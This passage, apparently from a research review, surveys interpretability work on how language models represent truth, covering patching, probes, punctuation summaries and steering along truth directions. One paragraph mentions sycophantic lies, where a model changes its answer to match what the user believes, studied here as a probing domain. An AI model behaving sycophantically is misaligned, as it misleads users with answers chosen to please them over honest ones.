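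Du and colleagues report the transfer of the truth direction only from base to post-trained models, so their results do not conflict with the failures of patching from post-trained to base models. All six test sets consist of affirmative statements, apart from any negations among the miscellaneous facts, so the result does not show that post-training leaves the handling of "not" unchanged.

### When the states hold the truth but the answer is wrong

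Post-training changes the verdict on negated statements a great deal. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, preprint, November 2026) compares what probes can decode from a model's hidden states with what the model answers. It is mostly about whether models can recognize AI-written text, but Laubrock repeated the main analyses on Marks and Tegmark's publicly available city statements.

The repetitions use six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. One of them, Apertus 1.5 8B, dates from 2026. The dataset has 748 pairs of negated statements, including "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true. The prompt contains no labelled examples and asks the model to answer in one word whether the statement is true or false.

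Laubrock measures performance with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory. It depends on how often a true statement gets a higher log-probability difference than a false one. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative d′ means that false statements tend to get the higher difference. With 748 pairs, the maximum is 4.54. The probe scores in the table come from states at the last position of the prompt, two thirds of the way up the model.

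| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The probes score at or near the maximum in every model, but the answers of four base models are much worse. The OLMo 2 base model's answers rank a true statement above a false one in about 71% of comparisons. For Apertus the figure is only about 27%, so its base model usually ranks the false statement higher. Post-training fixes the answers in all four models. The two Gemma results are less certain because the base models put only 18 to 32% of their probability on the two answer words.

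The base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus had almost no trouble with the same kind of statement without "not", where d′ was at least 4.38. Laubrock trained a probe on those plain statements and applied it to the negated ones. In the base models, it sorted them the wrong way round, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. The probe's direction seems to reflect whether the city belongs to the country, regardless of the negation. This may explain the base models' trouble with negated statements, but Laubrock did not test whether their answers follow this direction statement by statement. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe sorted the negated statements correctly, with a d′ of +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus.

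Fine-tuning had probably trained both models on the task. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and estimated that Apertus's contained about 2,300. Those examples may have caused the repair, but their presence doesn't prove it.

### Which states carry the repair

Laubrock then used patching to find where the improvement arises. Both runs use the same statement and differ only in the version of the model, so these patches don't repeat the LLaMA-2 sweep. They also replace all the states in one part of the prompt at once, such as every token of the statement, so they can't separate the effect of the country from that of the full stop.

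At layer 16 of 32, Laubrock copied the SFT model's hidden states into the base model at the positions after the statement, using 300 pairs. These positions contain only the instruction to answer with one word and the cue "Answer:". The patch raised d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus, the full repair in both cases.

A sweep over 12 layers with 100 pairs shows the effect of patching lower layers. The next table gives the share of the gap between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 that each patch closed. The two columns come from separate patches, so they need not add up to 100%.

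| Layer of the patch, OLMo 2 | States of the statement | States after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

Patching in the SFT model's hidden states for the statement at layer 12 produces most of the improvement, even though every later layer belongs to the base model. By layer 16, the improvement comes from patching the positions after the statement instead. From layer 20 onwards, patching the statement has no effect, and patching the final position alone produces most of the improvement. The effect similarly moved to later positions in LLaMA-2, from the end of the statement to the colon.

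Laubrock's prompt puts the question before the statement, so the statement's states could have changed because the model understood the task better. But the result held when the statement came first. In that order the statement's states can't contain anything about the question, and they still transferred 75% of the repair at layer 12. Supervised fine-tuning must therefore have changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, even when no question precedes it.

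In Apertus, by contrast, the statement states never transferred more than 23%, while the states after the statement transferred 46% at layer 6 and 96% at layer 10. When the statement came first, patching in its states did not repair the base model at any layer. Fine-tuning here seems to have mainly changed how the later positions process the statement. But those positions already contain information from the statement when they are patched, so the patch shows which positions carry the improvement at that layer, not which computation produced it.

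In the two Gemma models that Laubrock compared before and after full post-training, the states after the statement also account for the whole repair from roughly the middle of the network onward. Results for earlier layers vary. In Gemma 3 12B, the statement's states transferred up to 45% at layer 12, and the instruction and question before the statement transferred 90% at layer 16 of 48 (95% interval 63 to 100%). In Gemma 3 4B, the post-trained model's statement states repaired at most 19% of the base model's deficit, but putting the base model's statement states into the post-trained model at layer 11 lowered d′ from 3.42 to 0.09. The later layers of the post-trained model evidently need a good representation of the statement, but supplying one to the base model is not enough to repair its deficit.

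Laubrock also built hybrid models, with the lower layers from one version and the upper layers from the other. Both OLMo 2 and Apertus still judged negated statements well when the first 8 layers came from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, but they lost the improvement from SFT when the first 16 layers came from the base model. The weights that matter most for this improvement are therefore in layers 9 to 16, close to the layers where the middle group appeared in LLaMA-2.

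The successful patches into base models seem to contradict Du and colleagues, who found that states from a post-trained model often fail when patched into a base model. Part of the difference may come from replacing many states at once instead of one. The measures also differ. Du and colleagues look at how far D rises, while d′ depends only on the order of the statements. If the base model responds weakly to the patched states but still ranks true statements above false ones, D will hardly move, but d′ can reach its maximum. The models and statements differ too, so finding out which explanation is right would require applying both measures to the same patches.

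## Tests of whether punctuation carries a summary of the sentence

In most of the LLaMA-2 grids, replacing the hidden state at the full stop shifted the verdict. One explanation is that the model stores a summary of the sentence there. A full stop or comma has almost no content of its own, but attention can gather information from the preceding clause at that position, and later tokens can then attend to it instead of to each word. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found this pattern while studying sentiment, which is whether a text expresses a positive or a negative attitude. They call it the summarization motif in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*.

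If punctuation carries a summary of the sentence, replacing only the punctuation's hidden state should change the model's answer. Replacing the words' hidden states should also have less effect when the researcher freezes the punctuation state at its values from the unmodified run. Without freezing, patching the words also changes the comma's state, just as patching "Canada" changes the full stop's state in the LLaMA-2 sweep.

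### Stories about two people and a party

Tigges and colleagues used short stories about two people with opposite tastes. In one, Carl hates parties and Jack loves them. Both get an invitation to a gala, and the text ends with "Jack feels very". They measured the difference between the logits for "excited" and "nervous". In the matching story, Carl loves parties and Jack hates them, so the answer should be the opposite. Each story contains both "loves" and "hates", so a model has to connect each preference with the right person and can't rely on the overall mood of the text.

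The model was Pythia-2.8b, which has 2.8 billion parameters and was the smallest they found that could do the task.

Tigges and colleagues used a slightly different patch from the one in the true-or-false experiments. At chosen positions, they replaced the value vectors, which contain the information that a position passes on. They kept the attention pattern from the original run, the set of weights that determines how much each position draws on earlier ones. If the pattern had changed too, the model might have attended less to the altered commas, and the patch would have missed information that the model normally draws from them.

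They compared three patches. The first two columns below show the results we would expect, given the measured effect of the full patch, if later tokens read only the words or only the commas.

| Values replaced | Expected if only the words matter | Expected if only the commas matter | Measured drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Words before the comma, with the commas frozen | 75% | 0% | 38% |
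| The two commas alone | 0% | 75% | 37% |

The result is almost exactly halfway between the two extremes. Tigges and colleagues call the commas a partial information bottleneck because much of the information passes through them while a similar amount reaches later tokens directly from the words.

The commas are identical in both stories, so their values can differ only because of the words before them. The 37% is therefore good evidence that later tokens use information stored at the comma. The fixed attention pattern limits this conclusion somewhat, since a model that could redirect its attention might offset part of the change.

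Replacing the commas alone shifts the average answer but does not reverse it. The scale of the percentages isn't entirely clear, but in another task in the same paper, a 75% drop went with a flip in 97% of cases. That makes sense if 100% means reaching the other text's value, as with the normalized effect. Because the two stories mirror each other, the average answer would then flip at a drop of around 50%. If 100% instead means a logit difference of zero, the drop would have to be even larger. The drop from replacing the commas is too small on either scale.

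### How the information reaches the end of the story

Tigges and colleagues also looked at which tokens the model attends to. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. The most important heads at the repeated name in the last sentence and at the word "feels" attended mainly to the comma after that person's preference. The heads that most affected the answer at the final token attended mainly to the name and to "feels". The information therefore seems to pass through at least two intermediate positions, first the comma and then the words near the end.

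A head can attend to a position without using the information there, so Tigges and colleagues patched individual connections between components and found that the heads relied partly on the comma. Some heads responded mostly to patching the phrases and others mostly to patching the commas, so the model may use partly different components to read a summary than to read the words themselves.

A model can also collect information for later use at tokens other than punctuation. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small short film reviews that ended "Conclusion: This movie is". Two attention heads gathered sentiment from the review's adjective and verb at this last "movie", and later heads read it from there. Tigges and colleagues found no such effect at the review's comma or full stop.

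### Distance and ordinary text

A summary should be more useful when the clause it summarises is further back in the text. To test this, Tigges and colleagues ended each preference with a full stop and inserted irrelevant sentences after it, such as one about a red hat. They divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them.

| Tokens of irrelevant text | Effect of the full stops relative to the phrases |
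|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

The full stops matter much less than the phrases at first, but slightly more once 22 tokens intervene. We can't tell from a ratio whether the effect of the full stops grew or the effect of the phrases shrank. Distance is also unlikely to be the only factor, because in the original stories the commas were about as important as the words before them, even without any irrelevant text.

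Tigges and colleagues ran a test on ordinary writing, using one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They selected reviews that contain a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They replaced the state at every comma with the dataset's average comma state, which removed any information those states held about the individual review. Accuracy fell to 81%, while guessing would give 50%.

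They got nearly the same accuracy, 82%, when they removed only the part of each comma's state that lies along a sentiment direction, the counterpart of a truth direction. So most of what the commas contribute to this task seems to be sentiment. Removing the same direction from every token lowered accuracy to 62%, so the commas account for almost half of that loss. Removing random directions from every token had almost no effect.

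This is good evidence that the result extends beyond invented stories, but one more control would strengthen it. Replacing the states of another common token, such as "the", with their average would show how much of the 19-point loss is specific to commas.

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that punctuation and minor words such as articles carry a surprising amount of information about the context. Deleting these tokens from the text consistently lowered performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on BABILong-4k, a test of reasoning over long texts. Deletion is less precise than patching because it removes a place where the model may store information and also makes the text ungrammatical, and either could lower the score.

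### Where GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma disagree

Later tests moved from sentiment to logical reasoning. Chauhan and Geiger, in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, found that the fine-tuned model gathers crucial information about rules and sentences at full stops. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (the conference version of *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*), Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) then compared GPT-2 small with a DeepSeek coding model and a Gemma model.

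Chauhan and colleagues used RuleTaker, a dataset of short passages with facts, rules and a question. In one example, Harry is tall and tall people are round, and the question is whether Harry is round. The possible answers are True, False and Unknown. They fine-tuned all three models on the dataset because none could do the task well without further training.

One experiment set hidden states to zero at one layer at a time. Punctuation counts as necessary at a layer if zeroing only the full stops and question mark makes the answers inaccurate, and as sufficient if the answers stay accurate when the states of all other tokens are zeroed. Another experiment replaced the hidden state at the first full stop with the one from a different passage and counted how often the model's answer then matched that passage.

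| | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.3 billion | 2 billion |
| Accuracy before and after fine-tuning | 27%, 96% | 44%, 93% | 45%, 96% |
| Layers where punctuation is both necessary and sufficient | 5 of 12 | 1 of 24 | None |
| Effect of swapping the first full stop | Highest at layer 4 | About 60% at layer 4, about 20% elsewhere | Negligible |

Gemma relied least on punctuation in both tests. Punctuation was sufficient in three of its layers but necessary in none of those three, so the same information must have been available at other tokens.

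In the GPT-2 zeroing tests, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient in the last five layers, 7 to 11. If the question mark is the last token of the prompt, as the format suggests, its state must determine the answer by the end in any model, as the final colon's does in the LLaMA-2 grids. The results from these layers would then be little evidence about whether punctuation summarizes the sentence before it.

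The full stops alone were necessary in layers 0 to 4, which fits the hypothesis better. But keeping only the full stops at layer 7 also left accuracy high, which is hard to explain. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a full stop before the question cannot contain information about what the question asks. Unless the prompt has another full stop after the question, the model must have answered without that information, perhaps because the passage alone makes some answers more likely.

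Low accuracy after zeroing also need not mean that the zeroed tokens held essential information. At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when only the question mark remained, but it fell as Chauhan and colleagues restored more of the other tokens while keeping the full stops at zero. They suggest that the additional tokens dilute the question mark. Whatever the reason, a model that does worse with more of its original states intact is not behaving normally.

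The swaps are easier to interpret because they insert a state that the model produced for another sentence. Suppose one passage begins "Dave is nice" and another begins "Ben is purple". Chauhan and colleagues replace the full stop's hidden state in the first passage with the one from the second, then ask whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, this worked in about 60% of cases at layer 4. By that layer, swapping the words of the first sentence had lost much of its effect. In GPT-2, the effect also moved from the words to the full stop, much as it moves from the city name to the end of the statement in LLaMA-2.

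It is unclear why Gemma differs. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with short context windows, which take in less text at once, rely more on compact summaries. Their own figures don't support this well, because DeepSeek responded to the swap much more strongly than Gemma despite having a window of about 16,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 in Gemma and 1,000 in GPT-2. The suggestion also conflicts with Tigges and colleagues' expectation that summaries become more important as models handle longer texts.

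Another possible explanation from Chauhan and colleagues is that Gemma learned partly by imitating a larger model. Fine-tuning might matter too, because they updated all of GPT-2's weights but trained only a small set of additional weights in the other two models. They call their explanations speculative, and the three models differ in too many ways to tell which difference is responsible.

### From sentiment to truth

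These experiments make it more plausible that the full stop in a true-or-false prompt holds information that the model uses for its verdict, but they do not show that this information is a truth value. A comma can summarize sentiment by collecting what words such as "loves" and "hates" already express, whereas no word in "The city of Chicago is in Canada" expresses falsehood. The model has to check the city and the country against what it learned in training, and the full stop could hold the result of that check or only the information needed for it.

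RuleTaker seems closer to a test of truth judgements because its answers include True and False, but the full stop in the swap experiment follows a fact that the model is meant to treat as true. The full stop's hidden state could contain the content of "Ben is purple" without any judgement about whether the sentence is true.

The difference between models also makes it less surprising that the full stop had no strong effect for the Spanish statement in LLaMA-2-70B. If reliance on punctuation varies between models and tasks, we can't assume that the full stop is the right place to look for a representation of truth in a new model. The strong effect at the country name in Llama-3.1 is another reason to test the last word separately from the full stop.

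The freezing procedure could do this for true-or-false prompts. A researcher would patch the states of the city and country while holding the full stop at its original values, then patch the full stop alone, keeping the attention pattern fixed both times. If patching the full stop produced most of the change in the verdict, later tokens would be getting most of their information from it. The full stop would be at best a secondary source if most of the change came from patching the city and country.

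## Moving a state along one direction instead of replacing it

Replacing a whole hidden state shows where in the prompt the model holds information that affects the verdict, but not what that information is. The full stop's state from the Toronto prompt may represent whether the statement is true, but it may also represent the city or how surprising the sentence was, and any of these could push the model towards TRUE.

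A narrower intervention keeps the target's hidden state and adds one vector to it. If that vector represents only truth, the state still represents Chicago and Canada, and only its truth component changes. A change in the verdict is then evidence about what information the model uses to judge the statement, as well as where that information is located.

Marks and Tegmark calculated a vector from one kind of statement and used it to shift the states that their sweep had picked out in statements of another kind. A vector calculated from statements about cities can't contain the meaning of a Spanish word, so if it changes the model's verdict on a translation, it must carry something that both kinds of statement share.

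### A truth direction from two averages

The simplest way to get such a vector is to average the hidden states of many true statements, average those of many false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The direction θ is the difference between the mean hidden states of true and false statements, so anything that appears equally often in both cancels out. In the cities dataset, each city appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so city names contribute almost nothing to θ. However, θ also includes anything else that reliably accompanies truth, such as how plausible the sentence sounds.

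The usual alternative is to train a logistic regression probe and use the direction it learns. This probe often classifies statements just as well, but its direction can be a poor choice for an intervention. Marks and Tegmark give a geometric explanation for this problem.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. A true statement adds (1, 0) to it and a false one adds (−1, 0). The fame of the city the statement mentions adds some multiple of (1, 1), whether or not the statement is true. The first number then depends on both truth and fame, while the second depends only on fame. A good classifier therefore uses the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first to remove fame and leave truth.

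The direction (1, −1) is right for reading truth from the state, but adding it to the state also lowers the second number, which makes the city seem less well known. The difference in means is (2, 0), because average fame is the same for true and false statements, so adding it changes only the first number.

Marks and Tegmark also show that if the states of true and false statements follow normal distributions with the same spread, logistic regression finds the difference in means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. The covariance matrix describes how the numbers in the state vary together. Multiplying by its inverse helps the classifier ignore other features, and also tilts the direction away from θ.

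### How far to move the state

Adding a direction to a hidden state requires choosing its length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average state for false statements gives the same probe score as the average state for true statements. For the difference in means, this scaling leaves θ unchanged.

For any other probe, the resulting vector is shorter. In the example, the classifier (1, −1) gives θ = (2, 0) a score of 2. It gives the vector (1, −1) the same score, so that vector already has the required length. Adding it raises the first number by 1, whereas adding θ raises it by 2, so a later layer that uses the first number would receive half the change.

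This scaling projects θ onto the probe's direction. If the two are 45 degrees apart, the scaled vector moves the state half as far along θ as θ itself would, and at 60 degrees only a quarter as far. The difference in means could therefore have an advantage partly because it moves the state further along θ. Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much of the advantage comes from this.

### Shifting the verdict on Spanish words

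The test prompts contain two labelled translations, one false ("fruta" means "goat") and one true ("carne" means "meat"), followed by the statement to judge. Marks and Tegmark added the vector when that statement was false and subtracted it when it was true. They measured the result with the normalized indirect effect, which for false statements is

NIE = (PD after − PD false) / (PD true − PD false)

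where PD is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), and PD false and PD true are the averages for unmodified false and true statements.

The table shows how this works with invented probabilities.

| Statements (invented values) | P(TRUE) | P(FALSE) | PD | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, unmodified | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.40 | 0 |
| True, unmodified | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.50 | |
| False, vector added | 0.62 | 0.30 | +0.32 | 0.80 |
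| True, vector subtracted | 0.28 | 0.59 | −0.31 | 0.90 |

Adding the vector to the states of false statements raises their average PD by 0.72, or 80% of the 0.90 gap between true and false statements. Subtracting it from the states of true statements lowers their average PD by 0.81, or 90% of the gap. The NIE is calculated from averages, so an NIE of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the verdicts flipped. It can exceed 1 if the shifted false statements get a higher average PD than unaltered true ones.

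The next table gives the measured effects. The first number in each cell is for false statements and the second for true ones.

| Source of the direction | 13B, difference in means | 13B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | .77, .90 | .13, .19 | .58, .89 | .55, .99 |
| Cities and their negations | .85, .97 | .33, .52 | .81, .95 | .61, 1.00 |
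| "Larger than" | .71, .79 | .28, .27 | .67, 1.01 | .61, .96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | .26, .53 | .07, .13 | .66, 1.03 | .54, 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | .70, .54 | .05, .08 | .68, .27 | .18, .46 |

With statements about cities and their negations, the difference in means closes 85% and 97% of the gap in LLaMA-2-13B, compared with 33% and 52% for logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark report that the probes classify the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy can't explain the difference. Many directions can separate true statements from false ones, but an intervention has to change whatever the later layers use.

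The advantage is much smaller in LLaMA-2-70B, where logistic regression does slightly better at turning TRUE verdicts into FALSE ones when the direction is computed from statements about cities, with or without their negations. The larger advantage in the 13B model therefore doesn't establish a general rule about the two methods.

Accuracy also doesn't predict the effect when only the training data change. In the 13B model, a probe trained on both number datasets classified the Spanish statements better than one trained on "larger than" alone. But its difference in means had a much weaker effect (.26 and .53, compared with .71 and .79 for "larger than" alone). Marks and Tegmark call this surprising but don't explain it.

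An NIE near 1 also doesn't show that a single shift by the usual distance between true and false statements would reverse the verdict. Marks and Tegmark added the vector to every state in the middle group, which covers the statement's last word and full stop over several layers. The residual stream is a running total, so each addition comes on top of the earlier ones unless a later layer removes the vector. By the end of the group, the state may have moved several times the usual distance.

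### A direction from text that isn't true or false

The last row of the table casts doubt on the idea that these vectors work because they represent truth. For this control, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write passages of up to 100 tokens, such as the opening of a market report on sweaters, and ended each one with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The text makes no factual claim for the model to judge, so the difference in means should represent how expected the last token is.

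In LLaMA-2-13B, adding this vector still closed 70% of the gap for false statements, and subtracting it closed 54% for true ones. The vector had a larger effect than the truth direction from the two number datasets.

This is probably because truth and likelihood nearly coincide in the test statements. Across the Spanish translations, a statement's truth has a correlation of .95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives it. A model could use how expected a word is as evidence that the translation is right, and the vector would then change the model's verdict without representing truth.

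But likelihood is probably not the whole explanation. The direction from cities and their negations had a larger effect in all four comparisons, and for true statements in the 70B model the effects were .95 and .27. Including negations should also make the direction less dependent on likelihood, because true negated statements tend to be improbable. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the statement false.

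The interventions in the table used only affirmative translations, where a truth direction and a likelihood direction push the verdict the same way. Negated translations would provide a better test, since the correlation between truth and likelihood there is −.89. A truth direction should push the verdict towards TRUE whether or not the statement contains "not". A likelihood direction should push negated statements towards FALSE if the model judges how well the two words match and then reverses the result for "not".

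A random vector of the same length would be another useful control, because a large enough push might disturb the verdict whatever its direction. The weak results for logistic regression in the 13B model suggest that not every push works, but the scaling also makes those vectors shorter.

### How a patch along one direction can mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe another way in which a direction can change the output without being one that the model normally uses. They studied patches along a direction v of length 1. Instead of adding a fixed vector, such a patch gives the target's state the source's value along v and leaves the rest alone:

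patched state = target state + (p source − p target) v

where p is the state's projection on v, meaning how far the state extends in that direction.

The patch can change the output only if the source and target differ along v and later parts of the model respond to that difference. Makelov and colleagues point out that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. The state's value along the first, called disconnected, differs between the prompts but affects nothing later in the model. Its value along the second, called dormant, is the same in both prompts but would affect the output if it changed.

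The paper's toy network shows how the combination works. It has three hidden units and returns its input unchanged. The first and third units copy the input, while the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect on it, and all the information normally passes through the third.

Take an input of 1 as the target and 5 as the source.

1. The target's state is (1, 0, 1), and its output is 1. The source's state is (5, 0, 5), and its output is 5.
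2. Choose a direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The first unit is disconnected and the second is dormant.
3. The projections on v differ by 4/√2, entirely because of the first unit.
4. The patch adds this difference along v, which raises both units by 2. The new state is (3, 2, 1).
5. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source.

The patch succeeds completely, although it does not change the unit that normally carries the input. It takes a difference from a unit that has no effect and uses it to switch on one that is normally off. If the researcher replaced the first two units, the state would be (5, 0, 1) and the output would still be 1. It is therefore a warning sign when patching along one direction works much better than replacing the whole component.

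Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common inside MLPs. An MLP expands its input into a longer vector and then compresses it, and the compression discards many directions completely, so disconnected directions are easy to find there. They found a case in GPT-2, using a task in which the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John handed someone a drink, and then has to name Mary as the recipient. A direction inside one MLP seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task.

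They found the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. Because DAS optimizes only for that effect, it can easily settle on a combination of disconnected and dormant directions.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their group developed DAS, and they regard the disputed directions as real features of how the network represents information. The inputs determine which directions hidden states vary in, and a useful representation can include some directions that later weights ignore.

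They also argue that the test for an illusion can reject a correct direction. The test splits v into a part that has no effect on the next weights' output and a part that does, then patches along the second part alone. If the effect of patching becomes much smaller, v is classed as illusory.

Wu and colleagues apply this standard to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the input, and find that its direction counts as illusory. The part of that direction that the output weights use is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas patching the third unit itself moves it to 5.

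The counterexample depends on the length of the vector, though. The patch formula assumes a length of 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to 1, the patch moves the output all the way to 5 and the third unit passes the test. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but it doesn't make the difference between the two patches larger. The misleading direction from the toy example also passes after rescaling, so with only one output, the test still can't distinguish the two directions.

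Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 experiment is more practical. They count how often a patched model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. For directions inside MLPs, it did so between 0 and 4.2% of the time, while GPT-2 normally solves the task 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the change in the logit difference. Their patches shifted the model's preference between the names but almost never flipped it.

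### Whether truth directions have the same problem

Truth directions are less prone to this illusion than the directions in the GPT-2 experiment, partly because Marks and Tegmark shifted the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the illusion than patches inside an MLP.

The difference in means is also protected against misleading directions because its calculation doesn't involve the model's verdict. A dormant direction has nearly the same value in true and false statements, so subtracting one average from the other almost removes it. In the toy network, the difference between the two states is (4, 0, 4), with zero for the dormant second unit, so this method could not have produced the misleading direction.

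This protection applies only to the dataset that supplied the averages. Suppose some component of the hidden state differs between true and false statements about cities but not between true and false translations. θ would include that component, and adding θ to the state of a Spanish statement could change the verdict through a component that the model doesn't normally use for Spanish statements.

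High probe accuracy on the translations doesn't rule this out. One part of θ could separate the translations while another changes the verdict, as in the toy network. A researcher could test for this by splitting θ into the part that separates true from false translations and the remainder, then adding each part separately. If the remainder produced most of the effect, the shift would be weak evidence of how the model normally judges translations.

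### General and specific directions

Truth might not correspond to a single direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have some directions that separate true from false in many domains and others that work in only one. The paper tested definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, as well as sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to match what the user believes.

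Probes trained on one of the first five domains transferred well to the other four but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all domains together worked on all of them, so a general direction exists. To isolate the domain-specific directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated this several times. They then trained new probes on single domains, using what was left of the hidden states.

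They tested the effect of these directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they measured the difference in log probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a direction at layer 15 and measured how this difference changed.

| Direction | Average change | Change where the model was most confident |
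|---|---|---|
| Specific to one domain | +0.05 | about +0.10 |
| General | −0.07 | about −0.11 |

Most of the specific directions helped, while the general one made the model slightly worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. Such a mixture would still be useful for detecting falsehoods. They also note that the test consists of factual questions, whereas the general direction includes variation from sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation.

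The effects are very small. A change of +0.05 in log probability makes the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one, and a change of −0.07 makes it about 7% less probable. The directions strengthened answers that were already correct but had almost no effect where the model initially preferred the wrong answer.

In the same model, Du and colleagues had used a truth direction to make the model label false statements TRUE with near certainty. The experiments differ in ways that could explain the different results. Du and colleagues asked for a verdict on a statement in the prompt, while Ying and colleagues asked the model to recall an answer. Ying and colleagues also used logistic regression probes, which had produced the weaker directions in LLaMA-2-13B. It is therefore too early to conclude that general truth directions have no causal role. A difference in means over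 all the domains, tested on verdicts, would be a fairer comparison with the earlier work.

### One vector for every question

A fixed direction also leaves out whatever is particular to each statement. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) compares the two kinds of intervention on Yes/No questions about cause and effect. Some questions come with evidence that contradicts common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe could extract the answer that the evidence supports from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with over 99% accuracy, but the model's own answers were right only half the time.

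Ding and Zhang took 42 such questions that the model got wrong and changed the layer 27 hidden state at the last position of the prompt. The replacement states came from ordinary questions that the model had answered correctly.

| Change to the hidden state | Correct answers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Replace it with the state from a matched question | 24 |
| Replace it with the state from a random question | 13 |
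| Add the average difference between the matched states and the original ones | 8 |

They conclude that the useful information is specific to each question and that a single average direction misses most of it. This is hard to accept because layer 27 is the model's last, so replacing the final state there copies the other question's finished answer, just as it does at the final colon in a true-or-false prompt. The 24 successes should be the pairs in which both questions had the same correct answer, and the same explanation is enough for the 13 successes with random states.

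The average difference points from questions that contradict common sense to questions that agree with it. Both groups include questions with each answer, so this isn't a direction from No to Yes. Any fixed vector added at the last layer would also push nearly every answer the same way, so it couldn't correct both a wrong Yes and a wrong No. Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem by adding or subtracting θ depending on whether the statement was actually true.

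In a separate experiment, Ding and Zhang looked for the main direction along which a question differs from a reversed version that swaps cause and effect. Removing this direction from the states at layer 27 reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two versions by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Removing the main difference between two final states is bound to make the predictions more alike, so the 96% reduction is less informative than it seems.

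They also set each state's value along that direction to the average for commonsense questions. Accuracy rose from 50% to 51.2%, which is one question out of 80. The change raised the average value from 24.1 to 26.3, only about half a standard deviation. Raising it to 33.8 didn't help either, but here too, using the same value for every question can't push some answers toward Yes and others toward No.

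Both experiments would be better run at an earlier layer. At layers 8 and 16, the correct answer could already be decoded from the hidden state with the probe, but not yet with the model's output weights. A patch there would test whether the later layers use this information, rather than insert an answer that the output weights can already decode.

### How training could produce a truth direction

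These experiments don't explain why a model trained only to predict text would represent truth along a direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so a model that registers a falsehood can better predict what follows.

They found some support for this in a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events whose status was certain had not happened. If these were scattered at random, 0.044% of pairs of events from the same article would consist of two events that had not happened. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

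Ravfogel and colleagues then built a one-layer model small enough to analyse mathematically. Each training sequence consists of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". In a true sequence both attributes are correct, and in a false one both are random. The model can therefore predict the second attribute better if it detects whether the first is correct.

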